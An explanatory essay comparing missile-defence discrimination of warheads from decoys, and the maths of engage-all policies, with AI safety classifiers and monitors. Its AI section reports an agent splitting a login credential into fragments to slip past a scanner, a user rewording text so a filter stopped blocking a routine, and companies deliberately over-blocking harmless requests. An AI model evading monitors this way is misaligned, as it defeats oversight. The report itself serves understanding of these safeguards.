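# Engaging everything when threats cannot be identified: missile defence and AI safety filters

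## What is the problem of telling threats from harmless look-alikes?

A missile defence is a network of sensors and weapons for destroying a missile, or its warhead, before the warhead reaches its target. Suppose a country fires one long-range missile at a city on another continent. Once in space, the missile releases a nuclear warhead and ten harmless balloons with a thin metal coating. The defender's radars show eleven objects moving together, and the defender cannot tell from the radar which one is the warhead. The defender has a limited stock of interceptors (rockets that each carry a homing device up to collide with a target) and at most half an hour to use them.

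The defender can fire only at the object that looks most like a warhead, and risk choosing the wrong one, or fire at all eleven. Companies that run large AI models face a similar choice. A few of the people who ask a model about biology or computer security may mean to do harm. Many more are students, doctors or engineers, and the software that screens requests often cannot distinguish the two groups. The company can block only the requests that look plainly dangerous, or block all the doubtful ones as well.

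### Why the balloons keep up with the warhead

*Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American Physical Society, divides the flight of an intercontinental missile into three phases. In the boost phase, the rocket engines burn for three to five minutes and leave a bright plume. The midcourse phase begins when the last engine stops, and the warhead and everything released with it coast through space. This phase lasts about 20 to 30 minutes on a flight from North Korea to the continental United States. The terminal phase begins at an altitude of about 100 km, where air starts to slow the falling objects, and lasts less than a minute.

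A defender would prefer to avoid the balloons. The missile has not yet released them during the boost phase, but an interceptor based on land, at sea or in the air must typically be launched within about 500 km of the intercept point and less than a minute after sensors detect the missile's launch. The terminal phase leaves so little time that interceptors can protect only a limited area, such as one city and its suburbs. The midcourse phase may leave time for more than one attempt, and the system that now defends the continental United States intercepts missiles during this phase.

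Midcourse is also where a balloon makes the best decoy. In the vacuum of space, light and heavy objects released at the same speed follow the same path. Lower down, air drag separates them according to their ballistic coefficients. *Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000) gives this coefficient as W / (C × A), where W is an object's weight, A its cross-sectional area and C a number for how much drag its shape produces. The lower the coefficient, the sooner the air slows the object. A balloon is very light for its large area, so it falls behind the warhead.

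The atmosphere separates light decoys from warheads, but too late for most purposes. Lamb and colleagues estimate that this happens only in the last ten seconds or so before the warhead explodes. An interceptor built to work above the atmosphere cannot hit a warhead that has fallen below the interceptor's minimum altitude. If the target city is far from the interceptor base, the defender has to launch before the light decoys have been stripped away. Sessler and colleagues point out that an attacker can also add some heavier decoys, which stay with the warhead deeper into the atmosphere.

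Removing the balloons would not entirely remove the problem. A launch also leaves spent rocket stages and other debris, which travel with the warhead in what *How It Works*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, calls a "threat cloud". JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, wrote in a 2010 report excerpted by the Federation of American Scientists that even if an attacker uses no decoys, the defender must still tell warheads from booster stages and fuel tanks.

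### Simulation, antisimulation and masking

The deeper difficulty is that sensors give only indirect evidence of whether an object is a threat. *Discrimination Performance Requirements for Ballistic Missile Defense*, a 1994 article by Weiner and Rocklin from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, starts from the fact that warheads and decoys usually differ in mass. Radar cannot weigh an object, so engineers have to estimate its mass from other measurements, such as how it moves. Objects of different mass can give the same readings, so even a perfect instrument leaves some overlap between warheads and decoys. Attackers try to increase that overlap, and Weiner and Rocklin list three ways to do so.

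Simulation means making decoys look like warheads. A good replica needs the warhead's shape and radar reflection, and perhaps its spin and wobble. It may also need a small heater to match the warhead's temperature on infrared sensors. Sessler and colleagues think it plausible that such a decoy would weigh only a few kilograms.

In antisimulation, the attacker instead makes the warhead look like a decoy. In the example, the warhead would be inside a balloon of its own, and the defender would see eleven balloons. Radar waves cannot pass through the balloons' metal coating, but the warhead's warmth might still reveal it, so the attacker puts a heater in every balloon or, for a daylight attack, chooses surface coatings that set each balloon's temperature. Giving all eleven balloons different shapes and temperatures may work even better, because then no single balloon stands out. Defenders facing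 many objects often quickly discard the ones that look least like a warhead, so they may discard a disguised warhead.

Masking means varying or obscuring the signals from both warheads and decoys. The classic material is chaff, thin wires cut to half the radar's wavelength, or about 1.5 cm for the radars that Sessler and colleagues considered. A pound of chaff can contain millions of wires. The attacker makes many clouds of chaff and hides the warhead in one of them.

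Experts disagree about how well countermeasures work in practice. Sessler and colleagues concluded that any country able to deploy a long-range missile could also deploy decoys good enough to defeat the American defence then planned. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* disputes that confidence, citing a more mixed historical record. In 1961 Soviet engineers flew inflatable decoys against an experimental Soviet defence. Grigory Kisunko, who designed the defence and so was not a neutral witness, reported that its operators could tell the decoys from the warhead and intercepted the missile early. An early American chaff dispenser failed in tests to hide the warhead fully. Much of the evidence remains secret, so outsiders cannot settle the argument, but the old trials suggest that discrimination comes in degrees, and that a defender may have some ability to pick out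 the warhead but not enough.

### Two kinds of error

Discrimination is the task of telling real threats from harmless things that resemble them. In the simplest model, the defender's computers combine the measurements of each object into one score, which rises with the object's resemblance to a warhead. The defender then fires at every object that scores above a chosen threshold.

The defence can make two kinds of error. If a warhead scores below the threshold, nobody fires at it and it gets through. Leakage is the share of real threats that get through this way. If a balloon scores above the threshold, the defence fires an interceptor at it. This is a false positive, which missile engineers call a false alarm. Lowering the threshold reduces leakage but produces more false positives. Choosing the threshold is a problem in decision theory, and the answer depends on how bad each error is.

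The share of interceptors fired at balloons also depends on the base rate, which is the share of real threats among everything the defence sees. For a missile carrying one warhead and ten balloons, the base rate is one in eleven, or about 9 percent. Suppose the defender has respectable sensors and, at some threshold, fires at 90 percent of warheads and 10 percent of balloons. Each attack then produces an average of one false positive and 0.9 shots at warheads, so slightly more than half of the targets are balloons. If the missile carried a hundred balloons, the defender would fire at ten of them on average with the same error rates.

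If the defender lowers the threshold until every object passes, the false-positive rate reaches 100 percent, and no warhead gets through because the defender mistook it for a balloon. Against one warhead and ten balloons, a defender with eleven interceptors that never miss stops the warhead and wastes ten interceptors. If the defender has only four and cannot tell the objects apart, the warhead gets through seven times in eleven. The policy removes one source of leakage but depends heavily on the inventory, the limited stock that each engagement draws on.

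Lamb and colleagues describe the same problem. Against good balloon decoys, the defence would need to "engage all objects that could be warheads", and might run out of interceptors. "Shoot everything" is convenient shorthand for this policy, but no official doctrine found so far uses the phrase. A more exact term is an engage-all policy, where "all" means every object that could credibly be a warhead. This excludes, for example, a spent rocket stage that the radar has confidently identified.

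### Classifiers and monitors for AI

The closest AI equivalent of the radar and its threshold is a safety classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers as smaller AI systems that run alongside a large model, here Claude Fable 5, and detect requests for dangerous help. An input classifier checks what goes into the model and an output classifier checks what comes out. Anthropic's customer help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the checks cover files, search results and stored notes as well as the user's own words, so text on a web page can trigger a classifier even though the user didn't write it.

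When a classifier fires, the system may refuse the request, but more often Fable 5 passes it to a less capable fallback model, which can give an attacker less help. The user sees a notice of the switch and a label showing which model answered. An interceptor either hits its target or misses, whereas a fallback model still gives most legitimate users some kind of answer.

Harmless and dangerous questions about biology can have identical wording. Scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, so a question about growing it may come from a vaccine laboratory or from somebody who wants it as a weapon. The defender most wants to know the asker's intent, but the classifier has to infer it from other signs, just as a missile defence has to infer an object's mass in space. Anthropic also warns that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, which is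 the equivalent of antisimulation in missile defence.

In cybersecurity, the standard case is a request to search code for vulnerabilities, or security flaws. The code's owner needs a list of them to make repairs, but a thief could use the same list to break in. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use (useful for both defence and attack), low-risk dual use, and benign. The company says that legitimate work in the high-risk group differs from harmful work in who is doing it and with whose permission. A classifier given only the text of a conversation can rarely establish either.

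Anthropic has responded by lowering its threshold for blocking requests. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that the company blocks despite knowing they are probably harmless, to miss fewer of the harmful ones. It went further in biology, blocking almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5.

AI safety filters therefore produce false positives, some of them odd. Mike Loukides, who writes for the technology publisher O'Reilly, had used a Claude routine for months to read about a dozen technology news sites each day and pick out the important articles. Then another Claude model, Sonnet 5, blocked the routine as a cybersecurity risk. The likely trigger was a description of one site that mentioned vulnerabilities and exploits. After Loukides reworded the description, the routine ran in a new session. He accepts the logic behind such filters,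 since only a filter that rejects everything can guarantee that it blocks every threat, but he thinks the companies have set theirs far too strictly.

The problem is worse for AI filters than in the missile example because threats make up a smaller share of what they screen. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of requests is dangerous, but if it were one in ten thousand, a classifier with the error rates of the radar above would stop about 1,100 harmless requests for every dangerous one it caught.

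An AI agent is a model that runs programs, edits files and uses websites, sometimes for days without human supervision. A monitor is a system that watches what an AI does and raises an alarm. It often has to judge a whole series of steps, because each step may look harmless alone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from the company's own tests. After a scanner stopped an agent from using a login credential, the agent split the credential into two fragments and rejoined them later, so the scanner never processed the whole credential. OpenAI's monitor now reviews the full run and can pause it and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false.

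OpenAI goes further for the most serious alarms in its own research. Under the rule in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Doubt is a reason to stop, much as it is a reason to fire under an engage-all policy, although the limited resource here is staff time rather than interceptors.

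The comparison has a limit. The attacker built the balloons to deceive, and destroying one harms nobody, whereas most of the harmless requests that a filter stops come from people who had a good reason to ask. A missile defender who fires at everything may have no interceptors left for the next missile, while an AI company can keep blocking requests indefinitely and leave its users to bear much of the harm. Both still have to decide whether acting against everything is the right fallback when they can't reliably tell threats from harmless look-alikes.

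## When is it best to engage everything?

Engaging everything is sometimes the best policy available and sometimes a waste of interceptors. Fairly simple mathematics can distinguish the two cases, given a numerical measure of how well the sensors discriminate. Weiner and Rocklin based their 1994 analysis on one such measure, the k factor.

### Two bell curves and one threshold

In the simplest model, the scores of decoys and warheads follow bell curves of the same width, with the warheads' curve centred on a higher score. The k factor is the distance between the two peaks divided by the curves' standard deviation, a measure of their width. At k = 3 the curves hardly overlap. At k = 1 about one decoy in six scores higher than the average warhead. At k = 0 the curves coincide, so the score can't help distinguish warheads from decoys.

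Leakage, PL, is then the part of the warhead curve below the defender's threshold, and the false-positive rate, PFA, is the part of the decoy curve above it. As the threshold moves, the two error rates trace out the operating curve. For k = 0 this is a straight line, because firing at a random 60 percent of the objects means firing at 60 percent of the decoys and ignoring 40 percent of the warheads. For larger k the curve bends towards the corner where both errors are zero. Changing the threshold only moves the defender along the same curve, so getting onto a better one requires better sensors.

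If an attack contains M warheads and N decoys, the expected number of shots is

I = M(1 − PL) + N × PFA

where M(1 − PL) counts the shots at warheads and N × PFA the shots at decoys.

One of Weiner and Rocklin's examples has one warhead, ten decoys and perfect interceptors, which never miss. Suppose the defender will accept 10 percent leakage. The threshold then sits 1.28 standard deviations below the average warhead, whatever the value of k. The number of decoys above that line does depend on k, and the formula gives these averages:

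| k factor | Decoys above the threshold | Expected shots |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 24% | 3.3 |
| 1 | 61% | 7.0 |
| 0 | 90% | 9.9 |

The defender needs two more interceptors when k falls from 3 to 2, and almost four more when it falls from 2 to 1. The policy is odd at k = 0, where the defender learns nothing from the sensors and spares about one object in ten at random. This saves about one interceptor but lets the warhead through in one attack out of ten.

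None of these thresholds brings leakage to zero, because the tails of a bell curve never end and a warhead can have any score. Guaranteeing zero leakage takes all 11 shots, even with good sensors. At k = 3, cutting leakage from 10 percent to 1 percent raises the expected number of shots from 1.3 to 3.5, and cutting it to 0.1 percent raises that number to 6.4.

These figures are averages over many attacks. If the decoys' scores vary independently, the number of shots at k = 1 averages seven, with a standard deviation of about 1.6, so a defender with exactly seven interceptors will often run out. The chance that at least one warhead gets through also rises with the number of warheads, M. Even if the interceptors never run out, this chance is 1 − (1 − PL)^M, which is 65 percent for ten warheads at 10 percent leakage.

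### Why the likelihood ratio is the best score

A threshold works in this model because a higher score always means an object is more likely to be a warhead. This isn't always true of raw measurements. If warheads are at room temperature, while some decoys are colder and others are hotter, then firing at everything above a certain temperature is a poor rule, whatever temperature the defender picks.

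The solution is to turn each measurement into a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting that measurement from a warhead divided by the probability of getting it from a decoy. A ratio of 5 means the measurement is five times as common among warheads as among decoys. In the temperature example, room temperature gives a high ratio and both extremes give low ones, so a single threshold on the ratio works again.

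No other rule can beat a threshold on this ratio. Suppose a defender fires at some objects with a ratio of 2 and ignores some with a ratio of 5. The defender could stop firing at enough of the ratio-2 objects to spare 1 percent of all decoys, which would also spare 2 percent of all warheads. Firing instead at enough ratio-5 objects to include 1 percent of all decoys would catch 5 percent of all warheads. This swap leaves the false-positive rate unchanged and cuts leakage by three percentage points. The defender can keep making such swaps until every engaged object has at least as high a ratio as every ignored one, which is what a threshold on the ratio achieves.

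This is the idea behind the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Neyman-Pearson lemma* states that the likelihood-ratio test is the most powerful of all tests with the same significance level, meaning that for any given rate of one error it has the lowest possible rate of the other. Weiner and Rocklin give a version for missile defence, in which the defender wants the least leakage from a limited number of interceptors. The best policy is again to fire at every object whose likelihood ratio exceeds a constant, and the number of interceptors determines that constant.

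For two equal bell curves, the ratio is e^(k(x − k/2)), where x is the object's score in standard deviations above the average decoy. Halfway between the peaks, the ratio is 1. At k = 2, an object one standard deviation above the halfway point has a ratio of about 7.4. At k = 0, the ratio is 1 for every object.

The lemma does not determine where on the operating curve a defender should be. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, said that this choice "must be left to the investigator". They compared it to Laplace's problem of how many judges must vote guilty before a court convicts, where the answer depends partly on whether the punishment is death or a fine.

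### What each error costs

To choose a point on the curve, the defender has to put a cost on each error. Let c be the cost of a false positive and H the cost of a miss. Let p be the probability that a particular object is a threat, given its score and anything else the defender knows. Engaging the object wastes c if it is harmless, so the average cost of engaging is c(1 − p). Ignoring it costs H if it is a threat, so the average cost of ignoring is Hp. Engaging is the cheaper choice when c(1 − p) is less than Hp, which rearranges to

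p > c / (c + H)

If a miss is as bad as a false positive, the defender should act when the probability of a threat is above 50 percent. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 percent.

The same rule applies to many decisions outside missile defence. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donated kidneys, gives a false positive a weight of 1 and a miss a weight of 0.5, so the probability threshold for acting is two-thirds. Security alerts are closer to the missile case. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, assume that closing the alert on a real attack is ten times as bad as investigating a false alarm, so analysts should investigate any alert whose probability of being a real attack is above 1/11, or about 9 percent.

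Chowdhury and Tanvir add a safety rule that analysts investigate every alert whose probability is between 45 and 55 percent, because those are the most uncertain. But with a threshold of 9 percent, the analysts would investigate those alerts anyway. Once the calculation includes p and the two costs, uncertainty is not a further reason to act.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that maximising a detector's accuracy, the share of objects it classifies correctly, amounts to treating missed threats and false alarms as equally bad. A defender facing one warhead and ten decoys could be right about ten of the eleven objects by never firing. Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024 and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

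In missile defence, an interceptor is used up whether it hits a warhead or a balloon, so H has to account for the price of the shot. The standard model in weather forecasting deals with the same situation. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson considers a user who can pay C for protection and who loses L if bad weather arrives without it. The user pays C whether or not the bad weather comes, so the best rule is to act when its probability exceeds C/L. For winter road-gritting, Richardson cites a ratio of 0.125, so the road crew should go out if the chance of ice is above one in eight. Richardson's rule is the same as the one above if c is the price of a shot and H is the loss from a miss minus that price.

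The probability p depends on the base rate as well as the score. The odds that an object is a threat equal the odds before measurement multiplied by the object's likelihood ratio. With one warhead among eleven objects, the odds start at 1 to 10, so under the cost rule it is best to fire when the likelihood ratio exceeds 10c/H. In general, the cut-off is c/H multiplied by the number of harmless objects per threat. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) derives a similar condition for medical tests, with separate terms for the costs and for how common the disease is.

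### With no discrimination, the choice is all or nothing

When k is zero, every object has a likelihood ratio of 1, so each object's probability of being a threat is the base rate. The defender should engage everything if the base rate is above c/(c + H) and nothing if it is below. Firing at only some of the objects is never better than both of these options, because every shot has the same expected value.

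If one of eleven objects is a warhead, engaging everything wastes ten interceptors, at an expected cost of 10c. Engaging nothing leads to a loss of H. So the defender should engage everything only if H is greater than 10c. If the attacker adds 90 more balloons, H has to be greater than 100c.

Forecasters know this result well. Richardson uses it as his baseline, since a user who knows only how often bad weather occurs should either always protect or never protect. Stephenson (2025) proves the same result for forecasts with no skill, or random warnings, in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*. The user should always act if the event's frequency exceeds the cost-loss ratio C/L, and never act otherwise.

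When a defender cannot distinguish threats well, the best policy is therefore either to engage everything or to engage nothing. Which is better depends on the base rate of threats and the consequences of each kind of error, so poor discrimination alone does not justify engaging everything.

Real sensors usually have some discrimination, and then the best policy lies between firing at everything and firing at nothing, though it can be close to either. With a weak sensor (k = 0.5), the usual eleven objects and H = 20c, the least-cost threshold has the defender firing at 95 percent of warheads and 87 percent of decoys. If H is 5c, those figures fall to 13 percent and 5 percent. The policies are this far apart because the best threshold moves further from the halfway point as k shrinks. *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, an experiment on decision-making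 in monkeys, gives this distance as the logarithm of the cut-off ratio divided by k (which psychologists call d′). As k approaches zero, the distance grows without limit in one direction or the other, unless the cut-off ratio is exactly 1.

When a nuclear warhead is aimed at a city, engaging everything is an easy decision as long as the defender has plenty of interceptors. H seems far larger than the price of an interceptor.

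### Three ways to set the threshold

A defender can choose a threshold by minimising expected cost, by capping leakage and accepting however many shots that takes, or by starting from the number of interceptors available and accepting the leakage that results. The table compares these three methods for one warhead and ten decoys, assuming perfect interceptors. All figures are averages.

| k factor | Least expected cost, if H = 20c | Leakage capped at 10% | Four shots |
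|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 shots, 4% leakage | 1.3 shots | 0.7% leakage |
| 2 | 3.5 shots, 9% leakage | 3.3 shots | 7% leakage |
| 1 | 6.6 shots, 12% leakage | 7.0 shots | 29% leakage |
| 0 | 11 shots, no leakage | 9.9 shots | 64% leakage |

With good sensors the three methods give fairly similar results, but the results diverge as k falls. The defender who minimises expected cost ends up firing at everything, which uses more interceptors but prevents any leakage when the sensors are useless. If H were 5c, the same method would end with no shots and 100 percent leakage.

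A cap on leakage lets the defender avoid estimating the base rate or the two costs. It can also be easier to explain to a government or the public. But ignoring the base rate is also a weakness. If the sensors are useless, a 10 percent cap means firing at 90 percent of all objects, whether one in eleven is a warhead or one in a million. Whoever chooses the 10 percent is also making an unstated judgement about costs.

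With a fixed inventory, the defender ranks the objects and fires at the most threatening ones until the interceptors run out. Flores and colleagues distinguish decisions that draw on a limited resource from independent ones. When a hospital has a fixed number of intensive-care beds, giving a bed to one patient means refusing it to another, so a doctor cannot decide each case just by comparing a probability with a threshold. A defender with four interceptors cannot decide about each object separately either, because firing at one leaves fewer interceptors for the rest.

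Weiner and Rocklin calculated leakage for an attack of two warheads and four decoys against a defender with only two interceptors. The defender always did better after seeing the whole attack than when the objects arrived one at a time and each needed an immediate decision. A defender who sees everything first can fire at the two highest-scoring objects, while one who sees them in sequence may use both interceptors too early or still be holding one after the warheads have passed.

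For all three methods, the best policy is a threshold on the likelihood ratio, and only the position of the threshold differs. *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy* (2020) gives theorems showing this for limiting one error, minimising expected loss and minimising the worst case. Engineers can therefore build one good score before anyone has agreed on how to use it.

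### How scarcity raises the cost of a false positive

The cost of a false positive, c, depends on what else the defender could have done with the interceptor. If the factory can deliver a replacement before the next attack, c is roughly the purchase price. If it can't, wasting an interceptor may mean having none for a later warhead, and c has to include that loss.

The fixed-inventory method accounts for this automatically. Suppose k = 1 and the defender faces the usual eleven objects. With enough interceptors for eight shots on average, the defender can fire at any object with more than about a 3 percent chance of being the warhead. With enough for only two, the cut-off rises to about 14 percent. Under the cost rule, the first cut-off implies that a miss is 28 times as bad as a false positive, and the second implies that it is about 6 times as bad. A nuclear explosion does the same harm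 in both cases, so a wasted interceptor must count as almost five times as bad when the defender has only two shots.

Scarcity also weakens the argument that the defender should fire simply because a nuclear explosion would do enormous harm. Let v be the probability that an interceptor, if saved, will later stop a warhead that would otherwise get through. The interceptor's purchase price is tiny compared with the loss of a city and can be ignored. Firing now gives up an expected benefit of v times the loss of a city, while holding fire risks p times that loss. The loss cancels out, so the defender should fire if p is greater than v. The decision therefore depends on whether this object or some future one is the better use of the interceptor.

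Suppose a defender faces eleven objects, one of which is a warhead, and its sensors can't tell which. It should engage all eleven only if a saved interceptor has less than a one-in-eleven chance of being needed later and working. A country that expects a single missile should probably fire all its interceptors, but one that expects a second wave may do better to let some objects in the first wave go. That is a hard decision to make when any of those objects could be the warhead.

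More interceptors lower v and make engaging everything more attractive. Weiner and Rocklin conclude that a defence can make up for poor discrimination by buying more interceptors, but that this becomes expensive when discrimination is very poor. They also note that precise discrimination matters less to a defender with a large inventory, who is shooting mostly at decoys anyway.

### When the base rate or the costs are unknown

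So far, we have assumed that the defender knows the base rate and both costs. Purdue University's *Session 19*, a set of lecture notes on radar detection, identifies the two basic problems with the expected-cost approach: it is hard to specify the costs and hard to estimate how common real targets are.

Uncertainty about the costs is the easier problem if the defender can estimate their averages. Expected cost rises in proportion to c and H, so the defender can use the average of each in the rule. Working out a threshold for each possible cost and then averaging the thresholds would be a mistake. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with someone who looks at the sky each morning to decide whether to cycle or drive to work. When the cost of one kind of mistake varied between 10 and 90 points, with an average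 of 50, the best threshold for the average cost was not the average of the best thresholds for 10 and 90.

An unknown base rate is harder to handle because a defender may have no sensible average to use. The classic response is minimax reasoning, choosing the policy whose worst case is least bad. Schniter (2002), in *Hypothesis Testing*, shows that this is the same as minimising expected cost for the least favourable base rate, the one at which the best policy's expected cost is highest. *Design of Data-Driven Mathematical Laws for Optimal Statistical Classification Systems* (2016) explains that the resulting policy usually balances the two risks. In the missile model, the defender sets the threshold so that H × PL equals c × PFA, which makes the average cost per object the same at any base rate.

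When the sensors are useless (k = 0), minimax reasoning recommends engaging nearly everything, but not everything. The minimax defender fires at a randomly chosen share of the objects equal to H/(c + H). If H is 20c, that is 20 out of every 21 objects. The average cost is then about 0.95c per object at any base rate, whereas firing at everything costs c per object if all the objects are harmless. The least favourable base rate is one in 21, at which firing and holding fire are equally good under the cost rule.

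The main objection to minimax is that it ignores what the defender knows about the base rate. If only one object in 10,000 is a threat and H is still 20c, engaging nothing leads to an average loss of 0.002c per object. The minimax policy's average loss is still 0.95c, nearly 500 times as much, because it guards against a base rate that the defender may have good reason to rule out. The objection is weaker when an opponent can study the defence before choosing the mix of warheads and decoys, because the opponent will then look for the defender's worst case. Minimax over the base rate also doesn't help when H and c are unknown, because the defender still needs their ratio to find the threshold.

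Precautionary reasoning starts from the size of the possible harm. In its strong form, if a mistake could be catastrophic or irreversible, the defender should act unless somebody can show the object is harmless. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most serious alarms places the burden of proof the same way. In the cost rule, the strong form treats H as practically infinite, so c/(c + H) falls to zero and any possibility of a threat is enough. A defender who fully accepted this argument would engage everything even with excellent sensors, because no sensor reduces the probability of a threat to exactly zero.

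The precautionary principle is attractive because people are often more confident about how bad an outcome would be than about how likely it is. The main objection to its strong form is that acting can also cause grave harm, and the principle gives no guidance when either choice could lead to catastrophe. Firing the last interceptor at a doubtful object protects the city from that object but exposes it to the next missile, so the principle could support either firing or holding fire. To choose, the defender has to judge how likely each catastrophe is, which requires the probabilities that the principle was supposed to avoid.

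This objection does not rule out a milder kind of caution. The cost rule minimises the average loss, but many people would accept a somewhat higher average in return for a smaller chance of a disastrous total. Stephenson considered an example in which a hazard strikes on one day in 30 and protection costs a tenth of the damage. The threshold with the lowest average loss produced false alarms on 8 percent of the harmless days. The threshold that minimised the loss in an unusually bad month produced them on 23 percent. This supports acting more often than the cost rule recommends, but still far less often than every day.

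In Stephenson's model, a user who protects every day can predict the cost exactly, because protection always works and never runs out. Missile defenders can't assume either, because interceptors can miss and stocks are limited.

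## What do missile defenders do when they cannot tell warheads from decoys?

In the 1960s and early 1970s, American engineers planned to destroy incoming warheads by exploding nuclear weapons near them, because their interceptors could not steer accurately enough to hit a warhead. This also made it less important to tell warheads from decoys. The explosion would destroy any warhead within a certain distance, called the kill radius, so a defender facing a warhead and three decoy balloons close together could fire one interceptor at the whole group.

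The kill radius was too small to solve the problem. Space has no air to carry a shock wave, so the interceptors relied on neutrons to enter the incoming weapon and heat it until it melted. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, pointed out that this effect had a short range and that one explosion could stop only a limited number of warheads. CSIS's *The Evolution of Homeland Missile Defense*, which quotes him, also describes a 1950s Army study that found a more powerful explosion would add little to the kill radius. An attacker who spread the balloons widely enough could still make the defender fire at them one by one.

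The explosions would also have interfered with the defender's own radars. A nuclear explosion in the upper atmosphere ionises the air, which blocks radar waves for a while. American scientists observed this "blackout" during a high-altitude test in 1962. After firing at one group of objects, a defender might have been unable to see the next.

The Army study recommended waiting until air resistance had separated the decoys from the warhead. Light decoys fall noticeably behind the warhead at altitudes between 100 and 70 km, according to a 2012 study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. From 1963 the Army worked on a defence built around Sprint, a fast interceptor that would be based near likely targets and destroy warheads in the short time left.

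Waiting did not help against heavier decoys, and it meant that the nuclear interceptors would explode closer to the people below. A presidential science committee had warned in 1957 against using nuclear interceptors at low altitude to defend cities. A later Army design, meant to intercept warheads below 50,000 feet (about 15 km), would have been suitable only for defending hardened targets, such as missile silos.

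Safeguard, the one system of this kind that the United States deployed, combined Sprint with Spartan, a nuclear interceptor that worked above the atmosphere. By then the government had given up on protecting cities, and Safeguard defended a field of missile silos in North Dakota. On 2 October 1975, the House of Representatives voted to close it, one day after it began operating, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Ballistic Missile Defense Timeline*. It shut down the following February. As early as 1963, Pentagon analysts had concluded that the Soviet Union could add missiles for less than the United States would spend on stopping them.

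### How the present system chooses a target

Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), which now defends the continental United States, uses no nuclear explosives, so each interceptor's homing device, or kill vehicle, has to hit the warhead itself. This avoids blackout, but a collision destroys only one object. Because it happens in space, before the air has slowed the balloons, the defender again has to choose which objects to attack.

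GMD has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. Lamb and colleagues describe what would happen in an attack:

1. Infrared satellites and radars near the launch site detect the missile within about a minute.
2. The missile's engines burn out and it releases its warhead and decoys. Large radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain begin to track the cloud of objects.
3. Fire control centres try to pick out the warhead, predict where the objects will be, and launch one or more interceptors.
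4. Each interceptor accelerates its kill vehicle to about 7.2 km per second and releases it.
5. Two more powerful radars, one in Alaska and one on a floating platform in the Pacific, study the objects and try to identify the warhead. The ground stations pass what they learn to the kill vehicle.
6. About a minute before impact, the objects come into view of the kill vehicle's infrared sensor. Its computer compares them with stored information about how the warhead should look, chooses a target and steers into its path.
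7. Radars and satellites try to confirm that the kill vehicle has destroyed the object.

The defender therefore has to decide at step 3 how many interceptors to launch, before the kill vehicles have seen anything. The kill vehicles' view at step 6 is also poor. Wright (2019) explains in *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* that every object looks like a point of light until one or two seconds before impact. The sensor can measure the point's brightness and flicker, but not the object's shape. By the time the shape is visible, even an advanced kill vehicle could move sideways only about 20 metres, and the objects may be kilometres apart.

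The floating radar has such a narrow field of view that it cannot track several missiles at once, and the Navy or its contractors would have to move it into position before the attack. The Alaskan radar can track several missiles for a long time, but its longer wavelength gives less detail.

### Four or five interceptors for every object

Lamb and colleagues write that the defence would fire four or five interceptors at each object it could not identify, because a single interceptor may well miss. With four per object, the 44 interceptors are enough for 11 objects. The missile in the earlier example, with its one warhead and ten balloons, would use up the entire stock, leaving none for a second missile. With five per object, the stock covers only eight of the 11 objects, and the other three get through untouched.

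Test results suggest why the defender would want four interceptors. Lamb and colleagues count 20 intercept tests since 1999, of which 11 (55 percent) succeeded. If each interceptor has a 45 percent chance of missing and the misses are independent, the chance that all four miss is about 4 percent (0.45⁴).

The assumption that interceptors miss independently matters a great deal. Suppose instead that a shared fault makes every interceptor fail in one attack out of five, and that interceptors miss independently in the other four. The table sets the miss rate in those four attacks at 31 percent, so a single interceptor still succeeds 55 percent of the time overall.

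| Interceptors per object | Objects that 44 interceptors cover | Chance that all miss, if failures are independent | Chance that all miss, with a shared fault in one attack out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 22 | 20% | 28% |
| 3 | 14 | 9% | 22% |
| 4 | 11 | 4% | 21% |
| 5 | 8 | 2% | 20% |

With the shared fault, the third, fourth and fifth interceptors reduce the risk very little, and no number of interceptors brings it below 20 percent. The one-in-five chance of a shared fault is an invented figure, but such faults are a real possibility. Most of the interceptors went into their silos before their design had passed an intercept test, so many could have the same flaw. Poor discrimination is another shared fault. If the computers misidentify a balloon as the warhead, four interceptors will all target the balloon.

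An engage-all policy guards against that last mistake, because the defender fires four interceptors at the warhead however the computers classify it. It does not help against a design flaw, or against an attacker who has disguised the warhead so well that the defender leaves it off the list. Nobody has tried the policy on anything like this scale. The GMD programme has tested only one salvo, of two interceptors.

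Each of the present interceptors costs about $70 million, so firing all 44 would use about $3.1 billion worth. Replacing them would take a long time because the kill vehicles are complicated. The Pentagon expects to spend $18 billion over the lifetime of their successor, the Next Generation Interceptor, and to get 31 of them, including ten for testing, at an average of about $580 million each. That is about eight times the present price, but it covers the whole programme, so additional interceptors would presumably cost less.

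### What the tests have shown

Shorter-range American defences have been used against real Iranian missiles, but outsiders have to judge GMD from its tests, and even the number of successful tests is disputed. In a 2006 test, a kill vehicle struck its target a glancing blow without destroying the warhead. The Missile Defense Agency, which develops the system, counts this as a success, but Wright disagrees.

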